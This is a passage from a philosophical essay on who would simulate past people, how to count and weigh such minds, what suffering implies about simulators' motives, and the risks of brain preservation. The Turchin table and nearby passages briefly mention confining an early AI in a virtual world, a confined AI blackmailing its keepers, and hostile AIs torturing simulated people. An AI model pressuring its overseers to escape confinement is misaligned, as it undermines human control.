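A single actor could also change these shares greatly. If one of the five researchers ran a million experiments instead of 1,000, restored people would fall to 0.15% of minds and 23% of life-years, even if the other 99 actors changed nothing. We could therefore know what most future actors want and still know little about most minds, because the few actors who run the most simulations could create more minds than all the others combined.

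Computing budgets limit this somewhat. Each restorer in the original example provides 20 times as many life-years as each researcher does. If every life-year took the same amount of computing and the researchers had the restorers' budget, each researcher could run 20,000 experiments. Restored people would then have 75% of the life-years, the same as the restorers' share of the active actors. But they would be only 1.5% of minds, because when budgets are equal, actors who give people shorter lives create more people.

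A life-year has to mean a year as the person experiences it. Mogensen, Saad and Butlin note that a digital mind could pack many lifetimes into a few hours, because electronic circuits are much faster than neurons. An experiment that lasts 50 years for the simulated person might take the researcher an afternoon. Even counting experienced years may not be precise enough, since the same length of time can feel longer or shorter. Mogensen, in *Welfare and felt duration*, suggests that digital people might differ dramatically from us in how they experience time.

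### How many runs each purpose needs

In their typology of simulations, Turchin and colleagues guess how many detailed simulations an advanced civilisation would need for various purposes.

| Purpose | Suggested number of runs |
|---|---|
| Resurrect the dead | One, if done correctly |
| Work out what humans value by simulating them | Probably just a few |
| Generate training data for a new AI | Probably not very many |
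| Confine an early AI in a virtual world | Tens to thousands |
| Let a confined AI blackmail its keepers by making them unsure whether they are simulated | Tens to thousands |
| Make every possible hostile AI unsure whether it is simulated | Perhaps trillions |
| Study the Fermi paradox | Many, with no figure given |
| Entertain advanced beings | Perhaps most simulations, with no figure given |

These figures are given without a derivation, and any of them could be badly wrong. But the gap between one run and trillions would probably outweigh any difference in how many actors have each motive.

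The plan that might need trillions of runs is meant to protect humanity. People alive today would promise to ask any benevolent AI they later build to simulate every AI that might turn hostile. A newly built hostile AI would then have to consider that it might be in one of those simulations, with a benevolent AI watching how it treats the humans there. That would give it a reason to leave them alone. But each simulation needs humans, or characters that a superintelligence can't distinguish from humans, and some of the simulated AIs would presumably attack them anyway. If each run contained 1,000 conscious people, a trillion runs would contain 10,000 times as many people as have ever lived, and the plan could become one of the largest sources of short and dangerous lives.

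The figure of one run for resurrection leaves out failed attempts. If a restorer abandoned 50 reruns of history before one matched the records, up to 50 people could have lived only part of a life for each person who reached the afterlife.

In the same typology, simulations also range in size from a whole universe over trillions of years to one person's experience for a fraction of a second. Turchin and colleagues estimate that simulating one human mind takes between $10^{15}$ and $10^{20}$ operations a second, while simulating every atom in the observable universe might take more than $10^{80}$. They conclude that simulations that need little computation should be the most numerous.

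### When kind actors abstain

The past was full of suffering, which gives kind actors a reason not to simulate it. Turchin and colleagues argue that if most benevolent AIs abstain for this reason, indifferent or hostile AIs will run most simulations of the past.

Indifferent or hostile actors could run most of a civilisation's simulations even if nearly everyone in it is kind, because kind actors may choose to abstain. Suppose 1,000 actors could each rerun history once, and 900 of them are kind, 90 indifferent and 10 hostile. If everyone goes ahead, kind actors run 90% of the histories. If 99% of the kind actors abstain and all the others go ahead, kind actors run only nine histories, and indifferent or hostile actors run about 92% of the total.

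Abstaining doesn't make anyone worse off in this example. The number of unkind histories stays at 100, while the total falls from 1,000 to 109. Turchin and colleagues accept that abstention would reduce the number of simulations. In their illustration, the chance that people like us are simulated might fall from 99.999% to 99.9%, which would mean losing about 99 of every 100 simulations.

The argument depends on how many kind actors would abstain. Some might go ahead but switch off experience above a pain threshold, or decide that a long and happy afterlife makes up for the suffering. If more than 100 of the 900 kind actors did so, kind actors would still run most of the histories. Kind actors might also prevent the other 100 from running any, if they had the power, but only within their own reach, and some of the simulators might be aliens far beyond it.

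Such selection matters much less to someone with a preserved brain, because kind actors who refuse to simulate the past could still revive her.

### Many short simulations

In *How the Simulation Argument Dampens Future Fanaticism*, Tomasik (2016) thinks that most simulations are probably short, mainly because the computing power for one long simulation could run many short ones. He compares them to companies and computer processes, most of which are short-lived while a few last a long time. A long simulation also drifts further from the history it is meant to copy, and a simulation inside another simulation has less computing power. Simulators may be especially interested in the period just before a civilisation spreads into space, because so much of its future depends on what happens then.

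Simulations could be small as well as short. Tomasik calls a simulation "solipsist" if it contains one detailed mind in an otherwise superficial world. A simulator could run about seven billion of these with the computing power needed for one that included everybody on Earth. However, he doubts that most copies of an ordinary person are in solipsist simulations. The person's friends may need minds to be convincing, and so may their friends, so it might be easiest to simulate the whole population. Also, few simulators would want huge numbers of copies of one ordinary person, though they might want more copies of somebody rich or famous.

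Tomasik asks whether altruists should help people and animals now or try to influence the distant future. Let $E$ be the amount of experience on Earth over the next century or two, and $N$ the amount in a typical civilisation's entire future. A fraction $F$ of that future experience belongs to simulations of planets at our stage of development, so for each real planet like ours, simulated ones contain $FN$ of experience.

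Someone who helps others now does so on the real planet and also in every simulation where a copy of her makes the same choice. Her total effect is proportional to $E + FN$. If she tries to influence the distant future instead, she can succeed only on the real planet, because most of the simulations stop too soon. That effect is proportional to $NTD$. Here $T$ measures how much more it matters to influence a unit of future experience, which may be more intense and easier to control, and $D$ is a discount for the difficulty of influencing events so far away. The ratio of the two effects is

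$$\frac{NTD}{E + FN} = \frac{TD}{E/N + F} \approx \frac{TD}{F}$$

The approximation holds when $E/N$ is much smaller than $F$. The size of the future then doesn't affect the calculation, because a larger future contains more experience to influence but also more simulated copies of the person acting. With his guesses of $T = 10^4$, $D = 10^{-3}$ and $F = 10^{-6}$, trying to influence the distant future is still about ten million times as valuable. He says other reasonable guesses could reverse the result.

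He guesses $F$ by assuming that about one ten-thousandth of future experience goes to simulations of the past, and that 1% of those cover a stage like ours. So simulated people from the past could greatly outnumber everyone who has ever lived and still be a tiny minority of digital minds.

The guess for $T$ shows a weakness in every count so far, which is that they leave out how intense experiences are. Tomasik notes that if only 0.01% of future experience were 100 million times as intense as ours, that alone would make the average about 10,000 times as intense. A rare motive such as punishment might therefore account for most of the suffering while adding hardly any minds or life-years. Similarly, a rare effort to produce as much bliss as possible might account for most of the bliss.

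Animals could also change the totals. Tomasik measures experience in "sent-years". A typical human has one sent-year of experience per year, and a fly might have a hundredth as much. An accurate simulation of the past may need to include animals, and in one of his illustrations wild animals have 10,000 sent-years for every human one. If that ratio held for the historical years in the worked example, restored people would have less than 0.5% of all experience instead of 98%. Simulators could avoid this by using crude models for most animals, and Tomasik thinks such models might be enough for plankton or for decomposition underground.

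Future simulators might be able to run many short simulations but not want to. Tomasik acknowledges that with enough computing power, they might explore every interesting variation of a planet like ours using a tiny fraction of their resources, in which case $F$ could be extremely small. But he expects some civilisations to value such simulations for their own sake, and guesses that this would keep $F$ above about $10^{-15}$ or $10^{-20}$.

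When computing power is abundant, the important difference between motives is whether they can be satisfied. A historian stops when further simulations would not change the answer. A restorer eventually runs out of dead people to restore, and can then use spare computers only to give those already restored longer or better lives. Someone who wants as many minds as possible to exist never has a reason to stop, so even a few such people could create most of the minds.

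### Should every mind count equally?

Minds are harder to count when some of them are identical. *Replication Ethics* describes a hypothetical computer that runs the same life $N$ times, with every random event coming out the same way each time. It discusses whether this is worth about $N$ times as much as running the life once, or only about the same.

Bostrom (2006) argues in *Quantity of experience* that two brains in identical states have two experiences rather than one. If there were only one, copying a brain in agony would add no agony, which is hard to believe. Tomasik agrees that copies matter and cites another of Bostrom's arguments. In an infinite universe, every possible brain state probably already occurs somewhere, so if duplicates added nothing, nobody could cause any pain or pleasure.

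People who reject these arguments would have to revise the worked example. The figure for researchers would hardly change, because researchers vary their experiments on purpose. But the 15 restorers all bring back the same people, so on this view the 15 copies of each person might count as one until their lives diverged.

A mind's measure is the weight it gets when someone asks which mind they are likely to be. The simplest rule gives every mind the same weight. Turchin and colleagues propose instead that measure is proportional to the energy used to run the mind.

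Turchin and colleagues base their argument on Yudkowsky's thought experiment about the Ebborians, flat creatures whose brains are thick enough to slice into two thinner brains that think the same thoughts. In principle, an engineer could do the same to a computer by splitting each electrical charge, making two machines that perform the same calculation with half the energy each. If measure depends on the number of copies, it is unclear whether the original machine should count as one mind or two. If measure depends on energy, the count doesn't matter, because the two halves together use as much energy as the original. Turchin and colleagues think the splitting must have a limit, since any calculation needs some minimum amount of energy.

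Applying their rule means multiplying each term in the formula by the energy used per mind. Simulated people then count for less than biological people if the computers running them use less energy per mind than brains do. In the paper's example, each simulation is a million times as efficient as a brain, but there are a billion simulations, so a random observer is still very likely to be simulated. In the worked example, if the researchers' computers used a tenth as much energy per mind as the restorers' did, restored people's share would rise from 23% to 75%.

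The splitting problem is a good reason to doubt simple counting, but a weaker reason to use energy instead. If engineers moved a woman to a more efficient computer, she would have the same toothache, and it seems odd that it should count for less because it used less energy. *Quantity of experience* also argues that a system with unreliable parts, or with circuits that work partly in parallel, can produce a fractional number of identical experiences. That would allow for cases between one mind and two without making energy the standard.

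If a simulation's measure depended on its energy use, that would also be easy to exploit. Turchin and colleagues suggest that an advanced AI might deliberately waste energy on a simulation to increase its measure, perhaps to resurrect the dead or protect people from hostile AIs.

### Outnumbering hostile simulations

In *Back to the Future*, Turchin develops this into a plan to rescue people whom nobody can reach. Suppose a hostile AI is torturing a woman in a universe that has no contact with ours. A kind AI here creates 1,000 minds that remember everything she remembers, including the pain of a moment ago, but are no longer suffering. Turchin assumes that any mind that remembers her present moment as its most recent one counts as her next moment, whatever caused that mind to exist. She then has 1,001 next moments, and in 1,000 of them she is no longer suffering. If she considers each equally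 likely to be the one she experiences, she should be about 99.9% confident that the torture is about to stop.

The kind AI gives the 1,000 minds increasingly happy lives and may later merge some of them to save computing power. Meanwhile, the hostile AI continues the torture for another moment, and the kind AI creates another set of relieved minds to follow that moment.

The kind AI can't observe the other universe, so it doesn't know whom to rescue. It would have to generate minds at random so that every possible sufferer has a successor whose suffering has ended. That is too much work for one AI, so Turchin proposes that kind AIs across many universes each do a random part of it. To be sure of succeeding, they might have to turn most of the matter in their universes into computers.

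According to Turchin, the plan can work only if every possible universe exists, hostile AIs are very rare compared with kind ones, and identity depends on memory and similarity rather than an unbroken stream of consciousness. People must also be right to reason as if they were randomly chosen from among their copies. He thinks someone unsure about these assumptions might still give the plan a 10% to 50% chance of working.

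In the first version, the kind AI would have started by copying the woman's moment of agony, so that she couldn't tell which copy she was. Turchin accepts that his peers were right to reject this, because the AI would have created vast numbers of suffering minds in order to save them, even if no hostile AI existed. The current version starts with the first moment of relief, which removes most of this problem, but the new minds still wake up with fresh memories of torture.

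Nothing the kind AI does changes what happens in the hostile AI's computer. If the hostile AI was going to torture the woman for an hour, someone with her memories still suffers for that hour and notices at every moment that no rescue has come. Adding many happy people who remember being her reduces the fraction of her successors who suffer, but not the amount of suffering. Similarly, if a firefighter could create 1,000 unharmed replicas of a man trapped in a burning house, somebody would still need to go in and get him, even if the replicas really were the same man, because he would also still be in the fire.

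The probabilities are also doubtful. Turchin says that one relieved copy at each step would be enough, because the woman's chance of still being with the hostile AI halves each time and is 1 in 1,024 after ten steps. But after ten steps there are ten relieved people and one who is still suffering. If she is equally likely to be any of them, her chance of still suffering is 1 in 11. The 1 in 1,024 figure is right only if her measure is a fixed total that splits in half at every step, but elsewhere in the paper Turchin assumes that measure depends on the number of copies.

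Hostile AIs could respond by making more copies themselves. Turchin expects them to lose, since there would be far fewer of them and they couldn't coordinate in secret. But he concedes that one of them might pick a person at random and use a whole universe's resources to torture that person, and kind AIs would have no way to know who it had picked. He also warns that a mistake in such a project could cause the suffering the project was meant to prevent.

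The plan would benefit the relieved minds, if they were glad to exist. But to help someone who is already suffering, a kind AI has to interfere with the computer running her. It might do this by force, by offering the hostile AI something in exchange, or by taking the raw materials before the hostile AI could use them, but only in a universe it can reach.

### What experts expect

Forecasts of how digital minds will fare are rare. In a 2025 survey, Caviola and Saad asked whether the welfare of all digital minds would be good or bad on balance ten years after the first one appeared. The question was not specifically about revived or simulated people. Of the 67 participants, 52 answered, with a median of 5 and a mean of 4.4 on a scale from 1 (strongly negative) through 4 (roughly neutral) to 7 (strongly positive). One in five expected the balance to be negative.

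The optimistic respondents thought that developers might design digital minds to be happy, that happy minds might work or sell better, and that digital minds might be able to change whatever made them miserable. The pessimists expected companies to optimise for usefulness and neglect welfare. They also worried about boring work, a lack of legal protection, and suffering during training.

Respondents disagreed sharply about whether people would create these minds on purpose. The median estimate was that humans would create 37% of them intentionally, but many said almost none and many others said almost all. Intent matters because designers who don't know they are creating a mind won't try to make it happy. The median respondent also thought that 10% of digital minds' welfare would occur before release, during training and safety tests, and a minority expected a much larger share. In a resurrection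 project, the nearest equivalent to these pre-release minds would be people created in failed attempts, whom the sponsors might forget to count.

The median respondent expected digital minds to have a combined capacity for welfare equal to that of a billion humans within five years of the first one. If that is right, developers might have to decide how to treat a very large population of digital minds before they had much experience with a small one.

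These answers are weak evidence about how simulated people from the past would fare. The survey had a skewed sample and focused on machine-learning systems. Respondents also had to ignore minds created by other civilisations or by anyone who might be simulating us, as well as minds with much less capacity for welfare than a human. Their answers therefore exclude any minds created by alien researchers and some of the by-product minds that an AI might create without noticing.

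A median of 5 out of 7 is mildly encouraging about the first decade, but it doesn't show how many lives would be good or how bad the worst would be. Most of the minds respondents were considering would probably be working for somebody. A restorer who brings people back for their own sake would have a much stronger reason to make them happy than an employer would, while a researcher simulating a past famine would have a reason to leave them hungry.

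## What suffering in our own world would say about simulators' motives

Forecasts of how future people will treat digital minds are guesses about choices nobody has made yet. But if we are living in a simulation, somebody has already made those choices about us, and our lives are evidence of what they wanted. The famine, torture and childhood cancer in our world are evidence against a kind simulator. The less likely a kind simulator would be to include them, the stronger that evidence is.

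### The calculation

Assume for now that we are simulated, and that our simulator is either kind ($K$) or indifferent ($I$). Let $E$ be the observation that our world contains intense suffering. Bayes' rule gives

$$P(K \mid E) = \frac{P(K)\,P(E \mid K)}{P(K)\,P(E \mid K) + P(I)\,P(E \mid I)}$$

Suppose our simulator is equally likely to be kind or indifferent, and intense suffering has a 5% chance of occurring under a kind simulator and a 90% chance under an indifferent one. Observing intense suffering then lowers the probability that our simulator is kind from 50% to about 5%.

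These inputs are invented, and the answer is sensitive to the starting probability and to how the chance of suffering under a kind simulator compares with the 90% chance under an indifferent one.

| Chance of intense suffering under a kind simulator | Result if kind simulators start at 50% | Result if they start at 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 33% |
| 30% | 25% | 75% |
| 90% | 50% | 90% |

A kind simulator who invents people from scratch can leave cancer out, but one who reruns real history to recover the dead has to include most of the cancer that occurred. So the 5% is roughly a guess about what share of the people made by kind simulators are living through faithful reruns.

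The starting probability has to be consistent with that guess. In the earlier worked example, restored people made up 23% of those living ordinary historical lives, a figure based on the assumption that restorers repeat history, including its suffering. Starting from 23% and then applying the 5% would count the suffering twice. If restorers and researchers both reproduce history faithfully, suffering is equally likely with either, and the figure stays at 23%.

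Our world could also be much worse. Most people have friends and enjoy their food, which a cruel simulator would not need to provide. Suppose we add a cruel simulator to the kind and indifferent ones and give each a prior probability of one third. If a world as mixed as ours has a 5% chance under the kind simulator, 5% under the cruel one and 60% under the indifferent one, the probability that the simulator is indifferent rises to about 86%.

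### Excuses for a kind simulator

Unlike an all-powerful God, simulators have a possible excuse for suffering, because they may have had no better way to get what they wanted. The blogger Philosophy Bear, who asks whether our simulators must be bad people, applies this argument to Fedorov's project of raising the dead. If, as Turchin thinks, an exact copy of a person has to live through the original's suffering, the copy would have cancer because the original did, without anyone having chosen it.

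This excuse works better for suffering that shapes the rest of a person's life. A bereavement at 30 can shape someone's personality for the next 40 years. But the last week of a painful death shapes nothing later in that life, and a child who dies of cancer at two has few memories to recover. A kind restorer could leave out much of what those two people felt. Turchin would switch off experience above a pain threshold, so anyone in unbearable pain has evidence that she isn't in a simulation run by his rules.

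Philosophy Bear also imagines a simulator who wants as many happy lives as possible but sees little value in near-duplicates. After making every sufficiently different happy life, this simulator would create people with mixed lives like ours and move them to a pleasant afterlife when they died. Philosophy Bear cites the philosopher David Chalmers for the figure that a kilogram of matter could simulate a century of life for ten billion people. At that rate, a galaxy of about $3 \times 10^{42}$ kilograms could simulate about $3 \times 10^{52}$ such lives, and nobody knows whether the simulator would run out of distinct happy lives before reaching that limit. Unless they ran out early, only a small share of this simulator's people would have lives like ours, so the excuse would barely raise the 5%.

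A kind simulator might instead make up for the suffering later. In a conversation imagined by Philosophy Bear, a simulator explains that she would lose her research budget if she spent it on paradise, but that she has made sure every life is worth living overall, if necessary by adding an afterlife. *Theological Implications of the Simulation Argument* (Steinhart 2010) describes how such an afterlife could work. The computer running our world records each life, and after someone dies, the simulators use the record to re-create them, either in another simulation or in an artificial body in the simulators' own world. If simulations are nested, this could happen many times, with each new life one level closer to the unsimulated world at the bottom.

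Steinhart also tries to explain why simulators would make a world like this one. He infers that they value complexity, knowledge and drama, which he groups as "interestingness". His evidence is the simulations we make and how well our universe suits the growth of complexity. He adds that simulators are more likely to keep records of interesting lives. On this account, a woman who spends 40 years in bed with constant back pain is less likely than Napoleon to be compensated, though she needs it more.

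Drob (2023) points out in *Are you praying to a videogame God?* that an afterlife meant to compensate us for suffering would be another simulation, lasting only as long as the engineers wanted it and the base computer kept working. Expecting compensation also assumes that we can trust the simulators, which is what is in doubt. Nor does compensation explain why the suffering exists. A simulator who could give someone a thousand happy years could probably have left out her back pain, so the suffering would still need some other justification.

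The remaining defence is that much of the suffering never happened. Facal (2024), in *The Problem of Evil and the Simulation Hypothesis*, discusses Bostrom's suggestion that simulators might have given us false memories of pain. Facal replies that remembering pain can itself hurt, and that it is hard to see why anyone would add such memories. Other people's suffering is easier to doubt, since they might be programs that feel nothing. When a commenter on *Our Reality* raised this possibility, another replied that the entire Andromeda galaxy might be fake, but that the chronic pain they felt as they wrote was as certain as their own consciousness. The first commenter apologised but said that nobody else could take that report at face value.

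Both had a point, so two people in the same world can reasonably reach different conclusions. A man who has never suffered much might think a kind simulator would quite likely fill the world with unconscious sufferers. If he puts the chance of what he sees at 50% under a kind simulator, his probability that the simulator is kind in the first example is 36% instead of 5%. A woman in agony can't explain her own pain this way. She can accept that her pain is needed for accuracy, or that an afterlife will make up for it, because neither requires her to deny what she feels, but she would still have to trust somebody who is letting it continue.

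### Blaming programmers instead of God

Philosophers who defend God often explain murder and torture by saying that God gave people free will and some of them misuse it. That doesn't explain earthquakes and diseases, which they call natural evils. In *Natural Evil*, Dainton (2018) proposes that an advanced civilisation made our world, and that its designers are responsible for our diseases in the way that game designers are responsible for the violence in *Grand Theft Auto*. On this view, God made the bottom level of reality, which has far less natural evil, and allowed its inhabitants to act freely. The free-will explanation would then cover our natural evils too, because free beings would be to blame for them.

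Dainton mentions that elephants have 20 copies of a gene that suppresses tumours, while humans have one. It is hard to see why an all-powerful and loving God would give us fewer, but a careless programmer might have overlooked the difference. The proposal that designers made our world doesn't require conscious software, because they could have connected biological brains to a virtual world or built an artificial physical one. Dainton answers the objection that a good God would forbid world-making altogether by pointing out that our laws of nature already permit technologies that cause enormous suffering.

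*Natural Evil and the Simulation Hypothesis* (Johnson, 2011) had already argued that believers must accept this conclusion, and called it "very unpalatable". In a later blog post, Johnson (2012) compares the believer to someone who knows that Caleb could never do anything heinous, then sees evidence that he has murdered a baby. The sensible conclusion is that somebody else did it, not that murdering babies is acceptable. Similarly, a believer who is certain that God is good should conclude that somebody else designed our world. When readers asked why God would let a programmer design such a world, Johnson replied that believers already use free will to explain why God lets murderers act. He doesn't find that explanation convincing himself, but thinks believers who give it up face a worse problem.

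Dainton accepts that many believers won't like the idea at first, but thinks they could keep most of their beliefs. If the world outside the simulation closely resembles the one inside it, the events in their scriptures may have happened outside it too.

*The Omission Theodicy* (2025) places the simulation proposal alongside two older ones, which blame natural evil on fallen angels or on the sins of the first humans. Facal reports that Dustin Crummett, who also defends the simulation proposal, calls it a "subsumption theodicy" because it reclassifies natural evil as wrongdoing by created beings. Dainton prefers it to the fallen-angel proposal because science has left little room for spirits to interfere with the weather. Facal cites Crummett as doubting this objection. Fallen angels might, for example, have corrupted the laws of nature at the start and then left them alone.

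This way of defending God works only if the simulators did something wrong, so it fits careless or cruel simulators much better than it fits the excuses for kind ones. Drob warns that a simulator might follow no moral standards, and that even an infinitely powerful computer could be sadistic, so we have no reason to worship something merely because it created us. He also argues that values such as compassion hold in every possible world, simulated or not. If he is right, our pain matters as much as our simulators' does, though they may not care about it.

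### An AI that doesn't care

*Our Reality* concludes that our simulator is probably the paperclip maximizer described earlier, which studies its likely rivals and doesn't care about us. The paper treats suffering as evidence for this, since many people would think it immoral to create a world like ours, but an AI that only wanted information would have no such objection. It also argues that entertainment is a less likely purpose, because history has no satisfying plot and its genocides are uncensored. The paper's hypothesis would also explain why we seem to be living just before superintelligence arrives.

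If we are simulated, suffering in our world is evidence that the simulator doesn't care about us, but it doesn't favour an uncaring AI over an indifferent historian. Living shortly before superintelligence is consistent with being simulated by an AI that wants to study the period. But one commenter pointed out that a well-meaning AI would also have reason to study it, to learn whom it might meet. Another suggested that the simulator could be a civilisation that watches how others do philosophy to help correct its own mistakes.

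The authors list several reasons they might be wrong. One is that the AI could estimate what it wants to know without running simulations. Another is that the most efficient simulations might contain nobody who is conscious. A commenter compared this to how engineers simulate a car without modelling every molecule.

The second reason may be more damaging than it looks, because each of us can be sure of being conscious. Someone who wants to restore the dead has to make conscious people, while an AI that is only making a forecast would save computing power by leaving minds out where possible. Being conscious is therefore evidence that our simulator is a restorer. In the first example, if the equal starting odds counted all characters, with or without minds, and only one in 18 of the indifferent AI's characters was conscious, this evidence would cancel the effect of suffering and return the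 probability of a kind simulator to 50%. We don't know how many minds an AI could leave out, since predicting people accurately may require simulating their minds.

### What people inside a simulation can know

All these arguments rely on what we know about computers and motives, and if we are simulated, we learned all of it inside the simulation. Drob objects that it is very speculative to use our science to draw conclusions about the simulators' world, when that science may have been programmed into us from there. Harris similarly argues that anything we discover about how efficiently simulations can run is a discovery about our apparent world, and may not be true of the computer we are running on. The objection also applies to motives, because we judge what a kind simulator would do by thinking about human beings, whom our simulators may have invented.

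The objection can't rule out simulation, because anyone who distrusts our science on the grounds that we might be simulated has already accepted that we might be. If we are not simulated, our science is sound, and it suggests that civilisations like ours could one day make vast numbers of simulated people. This partly answers the objection, but it doesn't show what simulators want.

To learn about simulators' motives, we need some reason to think that they resemble us. We have one if we are in a historical simulation, because it would have to copy its makers' past closely to be useful to them. Human motives would then be decent evidence about theirs. A commenter on *Our Reality* made a more general argument by comparing simulations to science fiction. Most stories change only one or two things about the real world, so if we had only an alien world's science fiction, we could still infer that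 any particular feature was probably real. Another commenter replied that nobody has seen a simulation of this kind, so we don't know what simulators tend to change. That reply is persuasive if our simulators are aliens or AIs studying invented species.

The best answer relies on what would be true in any universe. Someone in agony is right that she is in pain, whatever is running her. Part of being kind is not making people suffer without a good reason, while an indifferent simulator doesn't need a reason. So suffering should still be less likely if the simulators are kind, even if we know nothing about their physics. We can't tell how much less likely, because we don't know what constraints they face or what good reasons they might have. If someone thinks there is an even chance that her ideas about simulators are worthless, and in that case would put the chance of suffering at 50% under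 either a kind or an indifferent simulator, then suffering lowers her probability of a kind simulator only to 28%, instead of 5%.

### Perhaps nobody is simulating us

We would also expect suffering if nobody is simulating us. Moving tectonic plates cause earthquakes whether or not anyone gets hurt, and evolution favours animals that feel pain because pain helps them avoid injury. A commenter on Philosophy Bear's post suggested that a moral ban of the kind Bostrom considered may hold, and that the world contains evil because it is not a simulation. Philosophy Bear answered that a few rogue simulators could defeat the ban.

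Facal builds on the commenter's idea to argue that suffering makes it less likely we are simulated. Facal argues that only a cooperative civilisation could build such a simulation, and that cooperation teaches people to care about one another. That concern spreads to outsiders, as it did when humans abolished slavery, gave women the vote and began to protect animals. Simulators would therefore probably care about us too. The argument has the same weakness as Cannon's Compassion Argument, since simulated people have nothing to offer as partners. Facal's evidence that concern spreads beyond partners also comes from a single species, and mostly from the last 300 years.

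Facal considers several explanations for the suffering. One is that a lone criminal runs our world. Facal doubts that one person would have the resources, but by Bostrom's estimate, a very small part of a planet-sized computer would be enough. Another explanation is that our suffering produces knowledge that prevents a pandemic in the simulators' world. Facal replies that the simulators could have used beings without feelings, but that may not be possible if the study depends on realistic human behaviour.

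Facal's general answer is that every such detail makes the simulation hypothesis less probable. That is true of a hypothesis that includes a complicated story, but the simulators' kindness is also an added detail, which the bare claim that we are simulated doesn't include.

The table shows how much this matters if we start with a 50% chance of being simulated, and if intense suffering has a 5% chance of occurring under a kind simulator and a 90% chance under an indifferent one or in an unsimulated world.

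| Share of simulated people whose simulators are kind, before we consider suffering | Chance that we are simulated, after we consider it | Chance that our simulator is kind, if we have one |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 0% |
| 50% | 35% | 5% |
| 90% | 13% | 33% |
| All | 5% | 100% |

If Facal is right that nearly all simulators are kind, suffering is strong evidence that we are not simulated. But in the 90% row, if we are simulated, our simulator is twice as likely to be indifferent as kind.

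For someone who is certain that a good God exists, the same evidence points the other way. Dainton argues that if she has no better explanation of natural evil, she should be almost certain that she is in a simulation, even if she would otherwise expect people to make few of them. If she starts with only a 10% chance that she is simulated, and thinks suffering like ours has a 90% chance in a simulation but only a 1% chance in a world that God made directly, then considering the suffering raises her 10% to 91%. An atheist who also starts at 10%, but thinks such suffering has a 90% chance whether or not the world is simulated, would stay at 10%.

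## Whether to accept preservation, and what safeguards can do

Living people can choose whether to have their brains preserved, though not whether they are already in a simulation. epocrates' *1 in 4 doctors say brain preservation after death could work* (2026) reports that several hundred people have done so and thousands more have signed up. They are all relying on the motives of whoever controls their brains when revival becomes possible.

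### Nothing to lose?

The usual argument for signing up for cryonics is that it can't make anyone worse off. Robert Ettinger argued in 1964 that frozen people would stay dead if unlucky, as they would have in the grave, and wake up in a wonderful future if lucky. Buben (2023), in *Dying to Live*, calls this the Cryonic Wager, a name from the philosopher David Shaw. It resembles Pascal's argument that even a small chance of infinite happiness justifies believing in God. Buben says that for someone who has already died, only money is at risk. Alcor, a large cryonics organisation in Arizona, charges $200,000 to preserve a whole body, which life insurance can cover for perhaps a few dollars a day.

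In game theory terms, the argument is that preservation weakly dominates burial, meaning that it never turns out worse and sometimes turns out better. If this were true and cost didn't matter, even someone who thought revival very unlikely should accept preservation. But the claim fails if there is even one realistic way for preservation to turn out worse.

The philosopher Daniel Story (2022), in *Cryonics*, describes four ways a preserved person might end up in a "Trap Situation", in which her life has permanently stopped being worth living and she can't end it. Preservation might damage her brain so badly that she wakes with incurable dementia, and machines then keep her alive for centuries. She might be unable to adapt to a society that prohibits suicide and can enforce the ban. Researchers might study her by barbaric methods and refuse to let such a rare specimen die. Or a company might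 upload her to a virtual world that makes money from its residents and doesn't let them leave. If she found that world unbearably depressing and the computer ran her mind at 1,000 times normal speed, 50 years would feel like 50,000 years of depression.

Story's (2024) journal article in *Cryonics* develops the objection without counting every conceivable horror. Story dismisses the fear that simulators are waiting to punish cryonics customers for billions of years, because no evidence suggests that they are. Story also discounts a botched revival that causes a few minutes of pain and then death, since that is about as bad as no revival. Story gives more weight to the risks of being used for research or placed in a tedious virtual world, because people already harm others when it is useful, and companies already run virtual worlds that some users find tedious.

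These examples refute the claim that preservation carries no risk, but they don't show that it is a bad bet. In 2022 Story suggested that refusing was arguably the safer and better option, like declining a bet with unknown odds and unknown stakes. Refusing is certainly safer, but it is better only if the possible losses outweigh the possible gains, and we can't judge that without knowing the odds. In the later article he leaves open whether preservation might be a good but risky bet.

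Story also objects that nobody can judge how good a distant future would be for them. Living there would probably change a person's tastes and goals, much as having a child does, and someone from 400 BCE could hardly have judged whether life in the modern United States would suit them. This makes the value of a good revival hard to estimate. The badness of torture is much easier to estimate, because torture would be terrible for almost anyone, whatever their goals. The objection therefore makes the bet look somewhat worse. It applies less to people who want to be revived out of curiosity, and Story accepts that they can rationally choose preservation.

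### When the bet is worth taking

Preservation is worthwhile when

$$p_g\,G > p_b\,B + C$$

Here $p_g$ is how much preservation raises the chance of a good revival, and $G$ is how good that revival would be. $p_b$ is how much it raises the chance of a bad revival, and $B$ is how bad that revival would be. $C$ is the cost. If we ignore the cost and use invented values of 5% for $p_g$ and 0.05% for $p_b$, preservation is worthwhile unless the bad revival would be more than 100 times as bad as the good one would be good.

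A long enough stay in the depressing virtual world could reach that limit. If a good revival gives someone 1,000 happy years, and each year in the virtual world is twice as bad as a happy year is good, then 50,000 years there would be 100 times as bad as the good revival is good, and the bet would break even. In his 2024 article, Story has the computer run ten times as fast, which would make the bet clearly bad at these odds. But $B$ is an average over all bad revivals, and many would be much shorter.

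Doubts about whether revival will work affect this calculation less than one might expect. Monash University researchers surveyed more than 330 US physicians, and about 28% found future revival somewhat or very plausible, according to the Cryonics Society's *28% of U.S. Physicians Say Brain Revival Possible*. A doctor who halves her estimate that revival will ever work should halve the chances of both a good and a bad revival, which leaves the limit at 100. But what she gives up for preservation then matters more. If someone gives up the equivalent of two happy years to be preserved, the limit falls from 100 to 96 when a good revival lasts 1,000 years, but to 20 when it lasts 50.

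People who would not accept torture in return for any number of good days should refuse preservation if it adds any chance of torture, even if they agree with everyone else about the odds. A reader of a 2008 essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky said that even a small chance of waking up in a horrible world put them off, but called this caution illogical, which it need not be. A person can be hopeful about the future and still think the worst outcome too bad to risk, although Yudkowsky, who urges people to sign up at once, treats refusal as a loss of hope.

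People who refuse preservation on these grounds may not apply the same standard to staying alive. A tyrant with advanced technology could trap the living as well as the dead, and most people accept this risk without thinking about it. Preservation might still be much riskier, because someone could be revived in a distant period about which we know almost nothing.

### Preserving everyone

In *Cryonics for all?*, Thau (2020) asks whether governments should fund, encourage or even require cryonics. She starts from a general principle of beneficence, argues that respect for autonomy favours such policies, and concludes that neither cost nor population growth rules them out. She thinks the most serious challenge is that revivers might make the preserved suffer. Buben reports that Thau considers societies that would revive people only to use or abuse them.

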